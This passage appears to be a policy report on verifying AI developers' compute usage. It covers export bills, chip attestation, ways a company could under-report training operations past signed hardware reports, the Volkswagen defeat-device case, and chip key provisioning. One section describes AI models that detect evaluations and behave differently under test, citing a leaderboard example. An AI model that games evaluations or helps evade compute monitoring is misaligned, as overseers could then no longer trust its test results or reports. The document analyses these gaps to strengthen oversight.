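In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report carried by the Office of Senator Banks, said that the main package of Senate amendments to the defence bill would include the Act and two other chip bills. The Senate's motion to take up the defence bill was then withdrawn on 23 July (BillTrack50, 2026). *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House version lacked comparable export provisions, which suggests that Huizenga's June amendment was not included.

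The bills gained momentum in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) links this to a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. House leaders of both parties backed adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill. The Trump administration had discussed the bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

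On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that the negotiators needed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the three chip bills had changed little and that people close to the talks expected the full text within days. Congress still had to pass the package. Eastland describes the Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad, so it still seems to allow either a technical check or a stock-take.

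### Nvidia's own requirement

Before Congress acted, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require overseas AI cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The requirement was meant to support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia would also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

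Converge Digest reports that Nvidia has published the source code of the program that collects the data, so customers can see what it sends. The program gathers readings from three generations of GPU but supports attestation on only the newest two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An auditor would therefore have weaker evidence about the H100 and H200, which belong to the older Hopper generation and were on sale well before the announcement.

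Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a company that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It does have commercial leverage as the seller. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners. Google does not buy its own TPUs from a seller, so no one can require it to join such a program as a condition of supply.

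A new Commerce rule comes closer to regulating what chips do. Kasanmascheff writes that since 19 November 2026, certain shipments to overseas data centres have needed a licence if the data centre supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or some other countries. The operator can also need one if it begins supplying such a company from covered chips already on site. An American developer that trains only its own models on its own chips would have no reason to apply, because it supplies computing power to nobody else.

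### Audits of the developer

Unlike export rules, laws on AI models govern the developer, so they can apply wherever it keeps its chips. An auditor could therefore examine chips kept in the developer's own country, if the audit covers them.

Illinois's SB 315 brings outside audits to AI developers. An audit of safety practices gives an outsider access to records, procedures and staff. It would cover TPUs only if the auditor's task included the systems behind the developer's claims, such as the program that adds up the computation in a training run. Even then, the auditor could inspect that program and its logs without having any right to examine a chip's firmware or the process that loads its identity key.

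Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so the auditor's access depends on what each company agrees to. Google could use it to give an expert access to its firmware signing and key-loading processes, which none of the laws discussed here requires, or it could limit the auditor to reading policies.

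The European Commission has the strongest powers of the three, and they apply to models offered in the EU even if the developer trained them elsewhere. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must document the computation used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy use, and give this to the Commission's AI Office on request. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model when these documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including its source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

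The energy figure is useful because an outsider can compare it with the electricity that a data centre drew. On a generous reading, the right to source code might also cover the software that counted the operations. But Article 92 concerns access to the model and does not mention accelerators, firmware or signing keys. An expert who obtained the counting program from Google could check that it adds correctly, but would need other evidence that the same program had run on the TPUs. A model that a developer trains and keeps for internal use may also fall outside the Act.

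## What does a signed report prove when the signer is the party being checked?

Suppose a future law did cover the chips a developer keeps for itself, and Google had to send a regulator a signed usage report for every TPU each month. The regulator would want the reports to come from real chips and to be unaltered. It would also want them to be fresh, so that Google isn't passing off an earlier month's figures, and complete, covering every chip and all the work it did.

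Ordinary attestation would not reveal a missing report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists the usual checks, which cover the signature, the software fingerprint and the challenge. Cloud customers rarely need a check for missing reports because they know how many machines they rented, but a regulator doesn't know how many reports to expect.

Engineers also designed attestation for parties with separate interests. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, defines separate roles for producing the evidence, judging it, and supplying endorsements and reference values. An organisation may fill several roles, but the implementer must then check that the security still holds "despite the lack of separation". A company that designs and operates its own chips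 fills every role except the regulator's.

### The keys behind each property

The regulator relies on the device identity key, and the designer's endorsement of it, as evidence that a report comes from a real chip. The IETF warns that anyone who compromises the process of installing the keys can forge this evidence. A manufacturer can generate a key on outside equipment and copy it into the chip, but then another copy may survive. Alternatively, the chip can generate its own key and release only the public half, but then somebody could add an impostor's public key to the batch awaiting endorsement. Google arranges this process, so it could endorse a key held in an ordinary server without breaking into anything. That server could then sign low totals in the name of a heavily used TPU. The regulator would know only that the report came from a device that Google calls a TPU.

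A signature exposes any change made to a report after the chip has signed it, as long as only the chip has the private key. This protects Google's reports against a hacker on the network or an employee who edits a file. It does not stop a company that kept a copy of the key, or that can write firmware to sign any figure it receives, from changing the number and signing again. The company would have to do this before filing, because a different version filed later would leave the regulator with two signed reports that contradict each other.

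Freshness is the most reliable property, because the regulator chooses the challenge and Google cannot sign a number it has not yet seen. However, the IETF points out that the values in a report may be much older than the signature, and makes the signer responsible for keeping them current. Firmware could read a counter that stopped on 10 March, attach April's challenge and sign the result, so the regulator would know when the chip signed the report but not when it recorded the count.

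No key guarantees that the reports are complete. The firmware signing key and the reference values determine how each chip counts, and the register of chips determines how many counts the regulator should receive. If Google controls all of these, the regulator cannot tell from the reports whether anything is missing.

### A fleet that under-reports

A hypothetical company runs 20,000 chips for about 87 days, each performing 10^15 operations a second, for a total of 1.5 × 10^26 operations. This assumes the chips run at full speed, which real fleets seldom do. An agreement requires extra safety tests above 10^26 operations, the level to which Erben and colleagues propose raising the EU's threshold, according to Ansari. The company's signed reports add up to 0.9 × 10^26, and every signature is valid.

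Each chip really performed 7.5 × 10^21 operations. The company could reach the lower total in several ways:

| What the company does | What the regulator receives | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves 8,000 chips off the register | 12,000 accurate reports of 7.5 × 10^21 | An independent count of the chips |
| Signs firmware that counts three operations in every five | 20,000 reports of 4.5 × 10^21 | An examination of the firmware that ran |
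| Runs firmware without a counter for 35 of the 87 days | 20,000 reports of 4.5 × 10^21, accurate for the other 52 days | Proof that the counting firmware was present throughout |

None of these cases involves a bad signature, because a signature authenticates the message and not the count. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction with a weather website. A trusted computer can prove that a program fetched its forecast from a particular site, but not that it is raining in New York.

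*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests several ways to make omissions visible. A chip could keep a running count of the reports it has produced, so that a deleted one would leave a gap. A counter that can only go up could advance whenever the chip runs without approved firmware, which would catch the company in the last row of the table. Chips in a cluster could also verify that the others run the required software. These are good defences when the regulator trusts the hardware and firmware that do the counting, but a company that designs its own chips builds the counter and signs the code that reads it.

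Compute accounting checks the report against an outside figure, the chips' total capacity. The verifier calculates this by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they were available, then asks the prover to account for all of it. Here the capacity would be 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which leaves 0.6 × 10^26 unexplained. But the designer also supplies the speed. If it rated the chip at 0.6 × 10^15 operations a second, the capacity would fall to 0.9 × 10^26 and nothing would be left unexplained. Baker and colleagues would check the claimed speed against known chips, or work it out from scans of the circuits. Customers who rent Google's TPUs can time the chips themselves, so a false rating would be hard to sustain. This check isn't available for a chip used only inside the company.

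Even an unexplained gap does not prove a lie. The company could answer that its chips ran at 60% of their rated speed, which would be normal for a large training run, or that the missing operations went into other experiments. Chips also often repeat calculations during training to save memory, which can cause honest confusion about what to count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An agreement would have to specify whether repeated work counts.

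The FlexHEG designs, which put a separate monitoring processor beside each accelerator, count the computation behind a particular model. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, each processor attaches a signed receipt to the results it passes on, stating how much computation went into them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds the operations performed on the local chip to those performed by the chips that supplied its data, and avoids counting the same work twice. Because the receipts trace the finished model back to its random initial weights, they would help to separate a large training run from unrelated experiments. They would also make it harder to leave out 8,000 chips that had contributed to the model, since those chips' results would arrive without receipts. However, the other processors would have to check for missing receipts,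 and a prover that signs their firmware can turn that check off.

### Reference values from an untrusted designer

If Google supplies the reference values, a match shows only that a chip runs firmware Google has approved. The IETF warns that an attacker who gains control of the reference values can undermine the whole attestation process, and a company that designs and operates its own chips has that control from the start.

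Publishing the source code would be the simplest remedy. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a check on AI agents' safety filters in which the verifier can compute the expected fingerprint itself from the filter's open-source code. Google may not want to publish its accelerator firmware, though, because competitors would read it too.

Baker and colleagues propose that the prover and the verifier produce the reference values together, by imitating a compliant start-up inside a protected environment. They only sketch the idea, but it would presumably work like this:

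1. The two sides agree on which pieces of software a compliant chip loads, and in what order.
2. Google places the firmware, encrypted, in an isolated environment on a computer that both sides trust.
3. A program that both sides have examined imitates the chip's start-up there and calculates the fingerprints that a real chip should report.
4. The fingerprints leave the environment, while the firmware stays inside. The regulator uses them as its reference values.

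This would stop Google from handing over an arbitrary list, but it would still produce a valid fingerprint for bad firmware. So the regulator would also want to test the firmware inside the environment, for example by running a job of known size and checking the count. Such a test fails if the firmware detects it and behaves correctly only while being tested, as Volkswagen's engine software did during emissions tests.

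Baker and colleagues note that confidentiality-preserving technology is secure only on equipment that the verifier has other reasons to trust, which would rule out a server whose root of trust is Google's Titan chip. In secure boot, the firmware also reports its own fingerprint, so malicious firmware could send the fingerprint of the clean version. Inspectors could do a stronger check by stripping sample chips down layer by layer and scanning the memory that holds the earliest start-up code, though a hidden circuit elsewhere on the chip could still defeat this check.

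The joint method remains a proposal. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues found that most of the research problems they listed were receiving little or no attention. Security engineers usually assume that somebody in the chain is honest, but here the designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user may all be colluding against the verifier.

### What self-attestation is still worth

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, likens a company's signed records to the logbook an aircraft's crew writes, and independent hardware evidence to a flight recorder. The recorder is valuable because its manufacturer seals it and an outside investigator opens it. In a self-report, Sokolov writes, "the witness is also the suspect". A company that designs its own chip also makes the hardware that produces the evidence, as if the airline had built its own flight recorder. Its signed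 records still have uses, and the keys improve them.

A signed report is most clearly useful against people who act without the company's approval. Sokolov tested this on a software imitation of a security chip, tying the record of an AI agent's action to a signed statement of the machine's condition. The checking program accepted the genuine record and flagged a machine whose model fingerprint had changed. It also rejected an old statement replayed under a new challenge and a false outcome attached to a genuine statement. The test was small and used no real security hardware, and none of its simulated attackers controlled the signing key or the accepted fingerprints. NCC Group's findings on Private AI Compute suggest that an outside attacker or a rogue engineer at Google would be in much the same position. The protection is imperfect, since researchers, some of them on low budgets, have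 repeatedly broken the security features of commercial confidential-computing products.

Self-attestation also means that a company needs more people to lie. One manager could type a lower figure into an unsigned form, but falsifying a signed report takes people who can write the false firmware, get it signed, and load it onto thousands of machines or keep those machines off the register. Any of them could reveal the scheme. Baker and colleagues expect the value of whistleblower programmes to depend on the number of accomplices and their loyalty, so needing more accomplices should make those programmes more effective.

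Signed reports also put the company's claims on record. If Google reports 0.9 × 10^26 operations over three months, that total has to be consistent with its later reports, its electricity bills, and whatever its researchers publish about the model. An investigator can recheck the old figures whenever new evidence appears. The company could still claim that someone stole its keys, but it would then have to explain why it had not reported the theft.

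For a prosecutor, the fingerprint in each report may be more useful than the total. Suppose a former employee hands over a copy of firmware that fails to count two operations in five. If its fingerprint matches the one in the company's reports, the prosecutor can show which reports the false counter produced and for how long. If it does not match, the case is harder, because the firmware may never have run or the chips may have given a false fingerprint. Knowingly giving false figures to a regulator is an offence in many legal systems, but a match would not establish intent, because firmware can also miscount by mistake. The prosecutor would have to establish intent from emails, signing approvals and testimony. The prosecutor would also need a reason to investigate, which the reports themselves would not provide.

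### Logs, published software, bug bounties and audits

Companies that want outsiders to trust their systems usually offer some of the following measures, which differ greatly in how much they would help with the fleet that under-reports.

A transparency log gives stronger assurance that nobody has altered a report. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that records signed statements in an irrevocable sequence and issues a receipt for each. The aim is that signers cannot "hide or shred the evidence" later. If another organisation runs the log, the receipts also give each report an independent date. A company that ran its own log might show one version to the regulator and another to the public, so the regulator would need to compare copies with other readers.

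A log can also reveal a missed report. If all 20,000 chips must file every month, anyone can see that one of them didn't file in March. But the 8,000 chips that never had an entry would leave no gap, and the false total of 0.9 × 10^26 would stay on the record as filed. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a signature may still verify after someone has found the signed information unreliable. An earlier draft of the design argued that logging encourages reputable issuers to review their statements carefully before signing. A reviewer at the IETF asked what makes an issuer "reputable", and a regulator could fairly ask the same. A log makes lying riskier for a company that expects someone to check the record, but someone still has to check it.

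If the designer publishes the chips' software, outsiders can derive the reference values themselves. They can also partly check whether the report is complete. By reading the counting program, or reverse-engineering it as researchers can with Apple's software, they could discover, for example, that it skips two of every five operations. They would still need evidence that the chips run the published version, and for a TPU that evidence depends on keys that Google arranged. Publication also wouldn't help outsiders detect unregistered chips.

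Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, help keep thieves and hackers away from the keys. They support the first two properties, that reports come from real chips and that nobody has altered them, but only against attackers other than the company. Baker and colleagues found that even companies with bounties rarely offer more than $100,000 for a critical hardware flaw. Security academics also told them that hardware companies seldom ask leading research laboratories to test their products. A researcher would find an in-house chip especially hard to test because it is not for sale. Someone who rents a TPU through the cloud can probe the software around it, but cannot open the chip or see the firmware on the machines that Google reserves for itself. A company that had hidden a false counter would have little reason to include it in its own bounty.

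Outside audits can help the most because an auditor can collect evidence that doesn't pass through the chip. An auditor could visit the data centre, record each chip's public key and give the list to the regulator. The IETF allows a verifier to trust individual device keys directly like this, instead of trusting every device that a manufacturer endorses. Google could then no longer add a nonexistent chip by endorsing a new key, although a copy of a genuine key might still exist outside the chip.

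The auditor could also count the machines and compare the total with the register, which is the only one of these measures that would expose the 8,000 missing chips. At least some of the records an auditor would need already exist. Ansari notes that cloud providers record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing and maintenance, and a company that schedules work on its own chips presumably keeps similar records. An auditor who sees only the records that the company selects still has to trust the company, so the right to choose which building to visit, and when, matters as much as access to the files.

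Ansari describes a four-level scale for AI audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues. Its highest level, which is close to what an in-house chip would require, includes short-notice inspections, hardware verification, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception. Brundage and colleagues consider the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", and NCC Group's remote review of Private AI Compute fell well short of them. Until audits improve, a regulator could verify that reports from Google's declared chips arrived on time and that nobody had changed the figures since, but it would have to rely largely on Google's word that the total was correct.

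## What does the Volkswagen emissions case show about self-certified devices?

Carmakers that sell in the United States also test their own cars and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the cars meet federal pollution limits. They need a certificate from the EPA before they can sell a model. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of breaking the rules for these certificates. Volkswagen had written the engine software, run the certification tests and reported the results, so its position was similar to Google's with its TPUs.

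### How the cars recognised a test

The standard American emissions test takes place on rollers in a laboratory. A driver follows a published schedule of speeds for about half an hour while instruments analyse the exhaust. Software can recognise the test because the wheels turn while the steering barely moves, and the speed follows that schedule.

According to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a joint announcement by the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB), Volkswagen's software turned the full emission controls on only when it detected an official test. In normal driving the controls did much less, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, gases linked to respiratory illness, at up to 40 times the legal limit. Carmakers have reasons to run the controls lightly. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers who had measured the cars, lists operating costs,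 engine costs and warranty claims among the factors a diesel manufacturer must balance against emissions.

The law calls such software a defeat device. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms*, a 2020 paper on how governments could regulate algorithms, notes that the American and European definitions are nearly identical. The European one covers any part of the design that senses something such as temperature, speed or gear to change how the emission controls work. In the United States, a manufacturer has to describe and justify such a device when it applies for a certificate, and Volkswagen had done neither. The company had already paid $120,000 in 1974 to settle an EPA complaint about devices that disabled pollution controls.

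### The on-road study

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired a team at West Virginia University to study the real-world emissions of diesel cars sold in America, not to look for fraud. Researchers in Europe had already found that diesel cars exceeded their emissions limits on the road by a factor of four to seven on average. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) date the first contact to November 2012. The team proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000.

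*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports road tests of three diesel cars, two rented from separate agencies and one obtained from a private owner. The researchers checked the cars for engine faults, then fitted portable instruments that analysed the exhaust while the cars were moving. They drove on a motorway near Los Angeles, through the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and up a mountain road that climbs about 1,000 metres, although not every car covered every route. One car also made a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle.

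CARB tested two of the cars on rollers in its own laboratory, so the team could compare each car's emissions in the laboratory and on the road. The tests also checked the portable equipment. In one run on the standard test, the laboratory instruments measured 0.018 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre and the portable unit measured 0.015.

| Car | How it removes nitrogen oxides | On the road (limit: 0.043 grams per kilometre) | On the standard test in CARB's laboratory |
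|---|---|---|---|
| A | A trap in the exhaust stores them | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 grams, about half the limit |
| B | A urea solution breaks them down | 5 to 20 times the limit, and about 6 times on the long trip | 0.016 grams, a little over a third of the limit |
| C | A urea solution breaks them down | At or below the limit, but about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst cars, A and B, as Volkswagens.

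The road test results did not prove cheating. The instruments and two occupants made cars A and B about a tenth heavier than the official test assumed, and hills and traffic also raise emissions. Car C emitted ten times the limit on the mountain road, while car B stayed within the limit when cruising at about 120 kilometres an hour on flat ground. The team suspected that a cleaning cycle in car A's soot filter caused part of its high emissions, and warned that the results applied only to these three cars. But every road test began with a warm engine, when the emission controls should work well, so it was hard to explain why two cars that passed in the laboratory did so much worse on the road.

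### From the discrepancy to a guilty plea

The study appeared in May 2014, and the EPA and CARB began their own investigations. In September 2015, 16 months later, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained defeat devices after the regulators demanded an explanation for the high emissions. They had considerable leverage by then, because a car with a defeat device cannot be certified and Volkswagen could not sell a car without a certificate.

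The EPA's first notice of violation, on 18 September, covered about 482,000 cars with four-cylinder engines. A second notice in November accused Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche of using a similar device in larger 3.0-litre diesels from model years 2014 to 2016, which emitted up to nine times the limit. Later that month Volkswagen officials told the EPA that all the company's 3.0-litre diesels sold in the United States since 2009 had one. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the final total at about 590,000 vehicles. Volkswagen agreed to a multi-billion-dollar settlement in 2016. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion for civil claims.

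These penalties followed a long period in which nobody outside the company noticed the scheme, which began with model year 2009 cars and lasted about six years. Thiruvengadam's slides about the study include the remark that "serendipity played a major role". The case is discouraging for anyone who hopes that insiders will expose a false usage meter, even one that needs many accomplices. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software and load it into several generations of cars, yet the regulators credit outside researchers, not an insider, with raising the questions. It is only one case, though, and an employee might have come forward if the scheme had lasted longer.

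### What regulators changed

A week after its first notice, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its compliance checks. It also tested Volkswagen's repairs instead of accepting them on trust. The EPA and CARB approved modifications for one group of cars at a time between January 2017 and July 2018, and in September 2017 they rejected the modification proposed for manual Passats.

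At the time of the study, American rules required on-road checks for heavy vehicles but not for ordinary cars. Cars that had covered at least 50,000 miles had to pass further tests, but these also took place on rollers. After the scandal, outside researchers at the West Virginia centre went on to measure five Fiat Chrysler vehicles both on the road and in the laboratory, according to WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017).

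Europe had started to change its rules before the scandal. A European Commission working group was considering making the test harder to anticipate, either by generating a random speed schedule for each laboratory test or by measuring cars on the road. ICCT (2014) combined data from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, including the three American ones, and most of the European data came from members of the working group. In 2016 the EU made road tests with portable instruments a condition of approval for new car models. It later required national authorities to test samples of cars already on the market.

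The EU's Euro 7 rules, adopted in 2024, add on-board monitoring, in which equipment in the car tracks its emissions over its lifetime and flags when they are too high. This is the closest thing in car regulation to a usage meter on a chip, because the manufacturer supplies the monitor and its software. The EU also kept the road tests, so an inspector can compare the monitor's readings with readings from another company's instrument.

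Even with better tests, nobody can be certain they have found every defeat device. Five years after the scandal, ICCT (2020) still listed undiscovered defeat devices among the things regulators did not know about American cars.

### Where an in-house chip differs from a car

The West Virginia team did not need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars. Anyone can rent a car without the manufacturer knowing which one they picked. Google, by contrast, knows who rents each TPU in its cloud, and it does not rent out the chips it reserves for itself.

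Regulators who found the defeat device in a few cars could also draw conclusions about hundreds of thousands, because cars of the same model and year normally have much the same software. They could still examine the evidence because the software was in privately owned cars all over the country. Google's TPUs need not all run the same firmware, and Google could replace it everywhere within days. A later inspector would find the new version and, at best, the old one's fingerprint in earlier reports.

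The law limits the grams of nitrogen oxides a car emits per kilometre, and the researchers measured exactly that at the exhaust pipe, where the engine software cannot alter the reading. Computation produces no such substance. An outsider can measure the electricity a chip uses and the heat it gives off, but these show only that the chip was busy, not how many operations it performed or for which model.

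The size of a deception also affects whether outside measurements can expose it. Car A emitted at least 15 times the limit on the road, so it made no difference that the portable unit's reading was about a fifth below the laboratory's. The hypothetical company with 20,000 chips told a much smaller lie by reporting 60% of its operations. If an outsider estimated the total correctly from the electricity bill, but the method was so rough that the true figure could be 40% lower, the estimate would be consistent with the false report. The company needs to hide only enough to stay below a threshold, and that amount could fall within the margin of error of any indirect measurement.

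Regulators also have less legal leverage over AI chips than over cars. A carmaker needs a new EPA certificate for each model year, so the agency can withhold it until the carmaker answers its questions. No American agency has to approve a chip that a company builds for its own use in the United States, and the European Commission's powers depend on the developer wanting to offer its model in the EU.

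### The comparison in AI research

Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the Volkswagen comparison to AI models. Ferrara defines a defeat device as something that detects an evaluation, covertly changes behaviour in response, and so performs differently in the test than in use. One example is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version to a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second, and then released a different version. Ferrara also argues that a model can learn such behaviour in training without anyone intending it, though critics dispute how far the main experiments support this.

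As a remedy, Ferrara adopts differential testing from car regulation. This method measures the same system inside and outside the test and treats the gap as evidence. Ferrara proposes a version for AI models that varies one possible cue at a time, such as the wording of a prompt or signs that someone is monitoring the model, but reports no trial of it and leaves a full legal analysis to later work.

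Volkswagen needed software that recognised a test because regulators could measure the exhaust themselves. If nobody outside the company could measure an in-house chip's true usage, the firmware for its usage meter could count only three of every five operations all the time. That firmware would not be a defeat device under Ferrara's definition, because it would behave the same whether or not it was being tested. The company would need to recognise a test only if an inspector could run a job of known size and compare the count. Differential testing also needs an independent measurement to compare with the chip's report.

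The problem remains even when secure hardware does the measuring. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes running safety tests inside protected hardware, so that outsiders can verify the results without seeing the model or the test data. The paper acknowledges that this still depends on trusted hardware providers, and the provider of an in-house chip is the company under inspection.

### A reason to doubt the lesson

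The Volkswagen case is weaker evidence against self-certification than it first appears, because CARB, which is independent of Volkswagen, tested cars A and B in its own laboratory with its own instruments, and both passed. An outside body that took over all the certification tests would have reached the same wrong result if it had used the same rollers and the same schedule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, makes the auditor's independence a core principle, but independence was not enough here because the cars could detect the test.

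Self-certification made the deception easier. The EPA relied on Volkswagen to disclose any switch in the software, and nobody else had a copy of the code to compare with the application. But the more useful lesson for chips concerns how the verifier tests them. A regulator that examined Google's firmware and ran a standard test job on a few TPUs would be doing roughly what CARB did when it tested cars on rollers. A closer equivalent of the road test would be to hide jobs of known size among a data centre's ordinary work and compare the meter's count with the true figure. Google would have to be unable to tell which jobs were the inspector's, which is difficult because its own scheduling program assigns every job to a machine.

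## Could a foundry or another outsider put the identity keys into the chips?

Test jobs hidden among a data centre's ordinary work could show whether a TPU counts correctly, but not how many TPUs exist or which of them signed a given report. To learn those things, a regulator depends on the device identity keys and their endorsements, and Google arranges both. Like most chip designers, Google pays a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, to manufacture its chips, and the parts pass through several other companies before they reach a data centre. One of these companies, or an inspector working alongside them, might create or endorse the keys instead.

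### From design to first boot

The documentation for two open designs, Caliptra and OpenTitan, describes how a chip gets its identity. Caliptra is a root of trust that a designer can build into a larger chip. It began at the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, and the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, now maintains it. It takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre, compared with around 800 square millimetres for a large accelerator. CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips among its committed uses, without naming the TPU. OpenTitan is a design for a security chip, which Google helped to start.

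A chip's identity takes shape over six stages:

1. The designer draws the circuits that will create, store and use the identity key, and writes the permanent start-up code. Both go into the masks, the stencils from which the foundry prints the chip.
2. The foundry prints the same pattern many times on each silicon wafer. Each copy is a die. All the dies have the same circuits, and none has an identity yet.
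3. A test machine touches each die with fine probes and marks the failures. A Caliptra die does nothing useful until the machine supplies an unlocking code. The machine then starts to write the die's fuses, which are memory cells that accept data only once. OpenTitan dies also receive an identification number, and the machine can lock them again before they travel to the next plant.
4. A packaging company cuts up the wafer, mounts the good dies (beside stacks of memory, in an AI accelerator) and tests the finished parts. In the sequence that CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* recommends, the part receives its secret here, derives its identity key and requests an endorsement. The tester then switches it to its production state, which closes most debugging access. Fuses record the switch, so nobody can reverse it.
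5. Another factory mounts the parts on boards and builds the boards into servers.
6. When the server first starts in the data centre, the chip derives its key again from the stored secret. The operator checks the endorsement before admitting the machine, and may add a secret and a certificate of its own.

It matters whether the root of trust is inside the accelerator or elsewhere on the board. According to CHIPS Alliance, a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass a separate security chip's checks, for example by inserting a device into its connections. A root of trust inside the processor is much harder to defeat. Google's documents on Private AI Compute describe keys bound to the Titan chips in its TPU servers. An outsider who endorsed only those keys could count the security chips, but would need further evidence to establish which accelerators they were attached to.

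### Three ways to make the key

A factory can inject the secret from a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes how the chip first creates a temporary key pair and sends out the public half. A server on the factory floor, with an HSM attached, encrypts the permanent secrets with that public key, so the test machine handles only encrypted data. OpenTitan does not rely on the foundry or the packaging company to keep secrets. On the factory floor, it relies only on this server and the chip itself.

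If an outsider ran the HSM, Google would not see the secrets on their way into the chip, but the outsider could keep a copy. Google's program would still decrypt the secrets inside the chip, so the outsider would have to examine it to make sure that it did not release a copy later.

Alternatively, the chip can generate the secret with its own random number generator and release only the public key. The plant and the endorser then never hold the private key, so they can't leak it. Caliptra supports both methods.

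The third source is physical variation. A circuit called a physically unclonable function turns tiny manufacturing differences, which GPU fingerprinting also uses, into a key. Chowdhury, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), a team at Intel, count this method among the most effective options. The chip can recreate the key when needed, so it has no stored key for a thief to read.

With the last two methods, an outsider would struggle to check that the key is unpredictable. Suppose that Google's circuit ignored the random number generator and calculated each secret from the chip's serial number and a master key that Google kept. Twenty thousand chips would produce different public keys that looked random, and no test on those keys would reveal that Google could reproduce every private key on an ordinary server.

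An outsider could reduce the risk by adding its own randomness. Caliptra reserves 32 bytes of one-time memory that the chip's owner can fill after delivery, and the chip then derives a second identity key from both the factory secret and the owner's secret. CHIPS Alliance intends this for buyers who fear that somebody stole the factory secret before the chip arrived. If a regulator used its own equipment to write the 32 bytes, someone who knew only the factory secret could not calculate the second key. But the regulator would still have to trust the circuit that combines the two secrets. The company would also have the chip afterwards, and Caliptra's threat model excludes attackers who take the chip apart.

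### How a certificate authority endorses the key

In CHIPS Alliance's sequence, the new chip produces a request containing its public key. The test machine passes it to a hardware security module (HSM) that holds the private key of a certificate authority, the body that signs endorsements. The HSM checks an authentication code that only a genuine chip should be able to produce, then signs the certificate.

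CHIPS Alliance explains that the check is there because, with the first version of Caliptra, someone between the chip and the HSM could have submitted their own key and had it endorsed as a chip's key. A dishonest plant might also inject the same secret into several chips. This would suit a company that wanted to hide chips, because chips that share a key look like a single chip.

The authentication code protects the designer against the plant, but it gives an outside endorser little protection against the designer, who normally knows or chooses the secret it relies on. The endorser would need to read the public key directly from each chip, using equipment it controlled, and check that no key appeared twice.

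*Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a slide deck by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues at Google and Microsoft, distinguishes three arrangements. The slides offer guidance to any chip company and don't describe what Google or Microsoft does.

| Arrangement | Who provides the secret | Who endorses the key |
|---|---|---|
| The company that designs the chip also uses it | That company | That company, at once or later from a secure database of requests |
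| One company builds the chip for another | The builder | The buyer, when the chips arrive |
| A company sells the chip on the open market | The seller | The seller |

An in-house chip falls under the first arrangement, in which the company also runs the provisioning equipment. Endorsing later could help an outsider, who could process the requests in bulk without staffing the plant. But the outsider would know only that the requests were in Google's database, not that each one came from a chip.

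### Adding a second identity after manufacture

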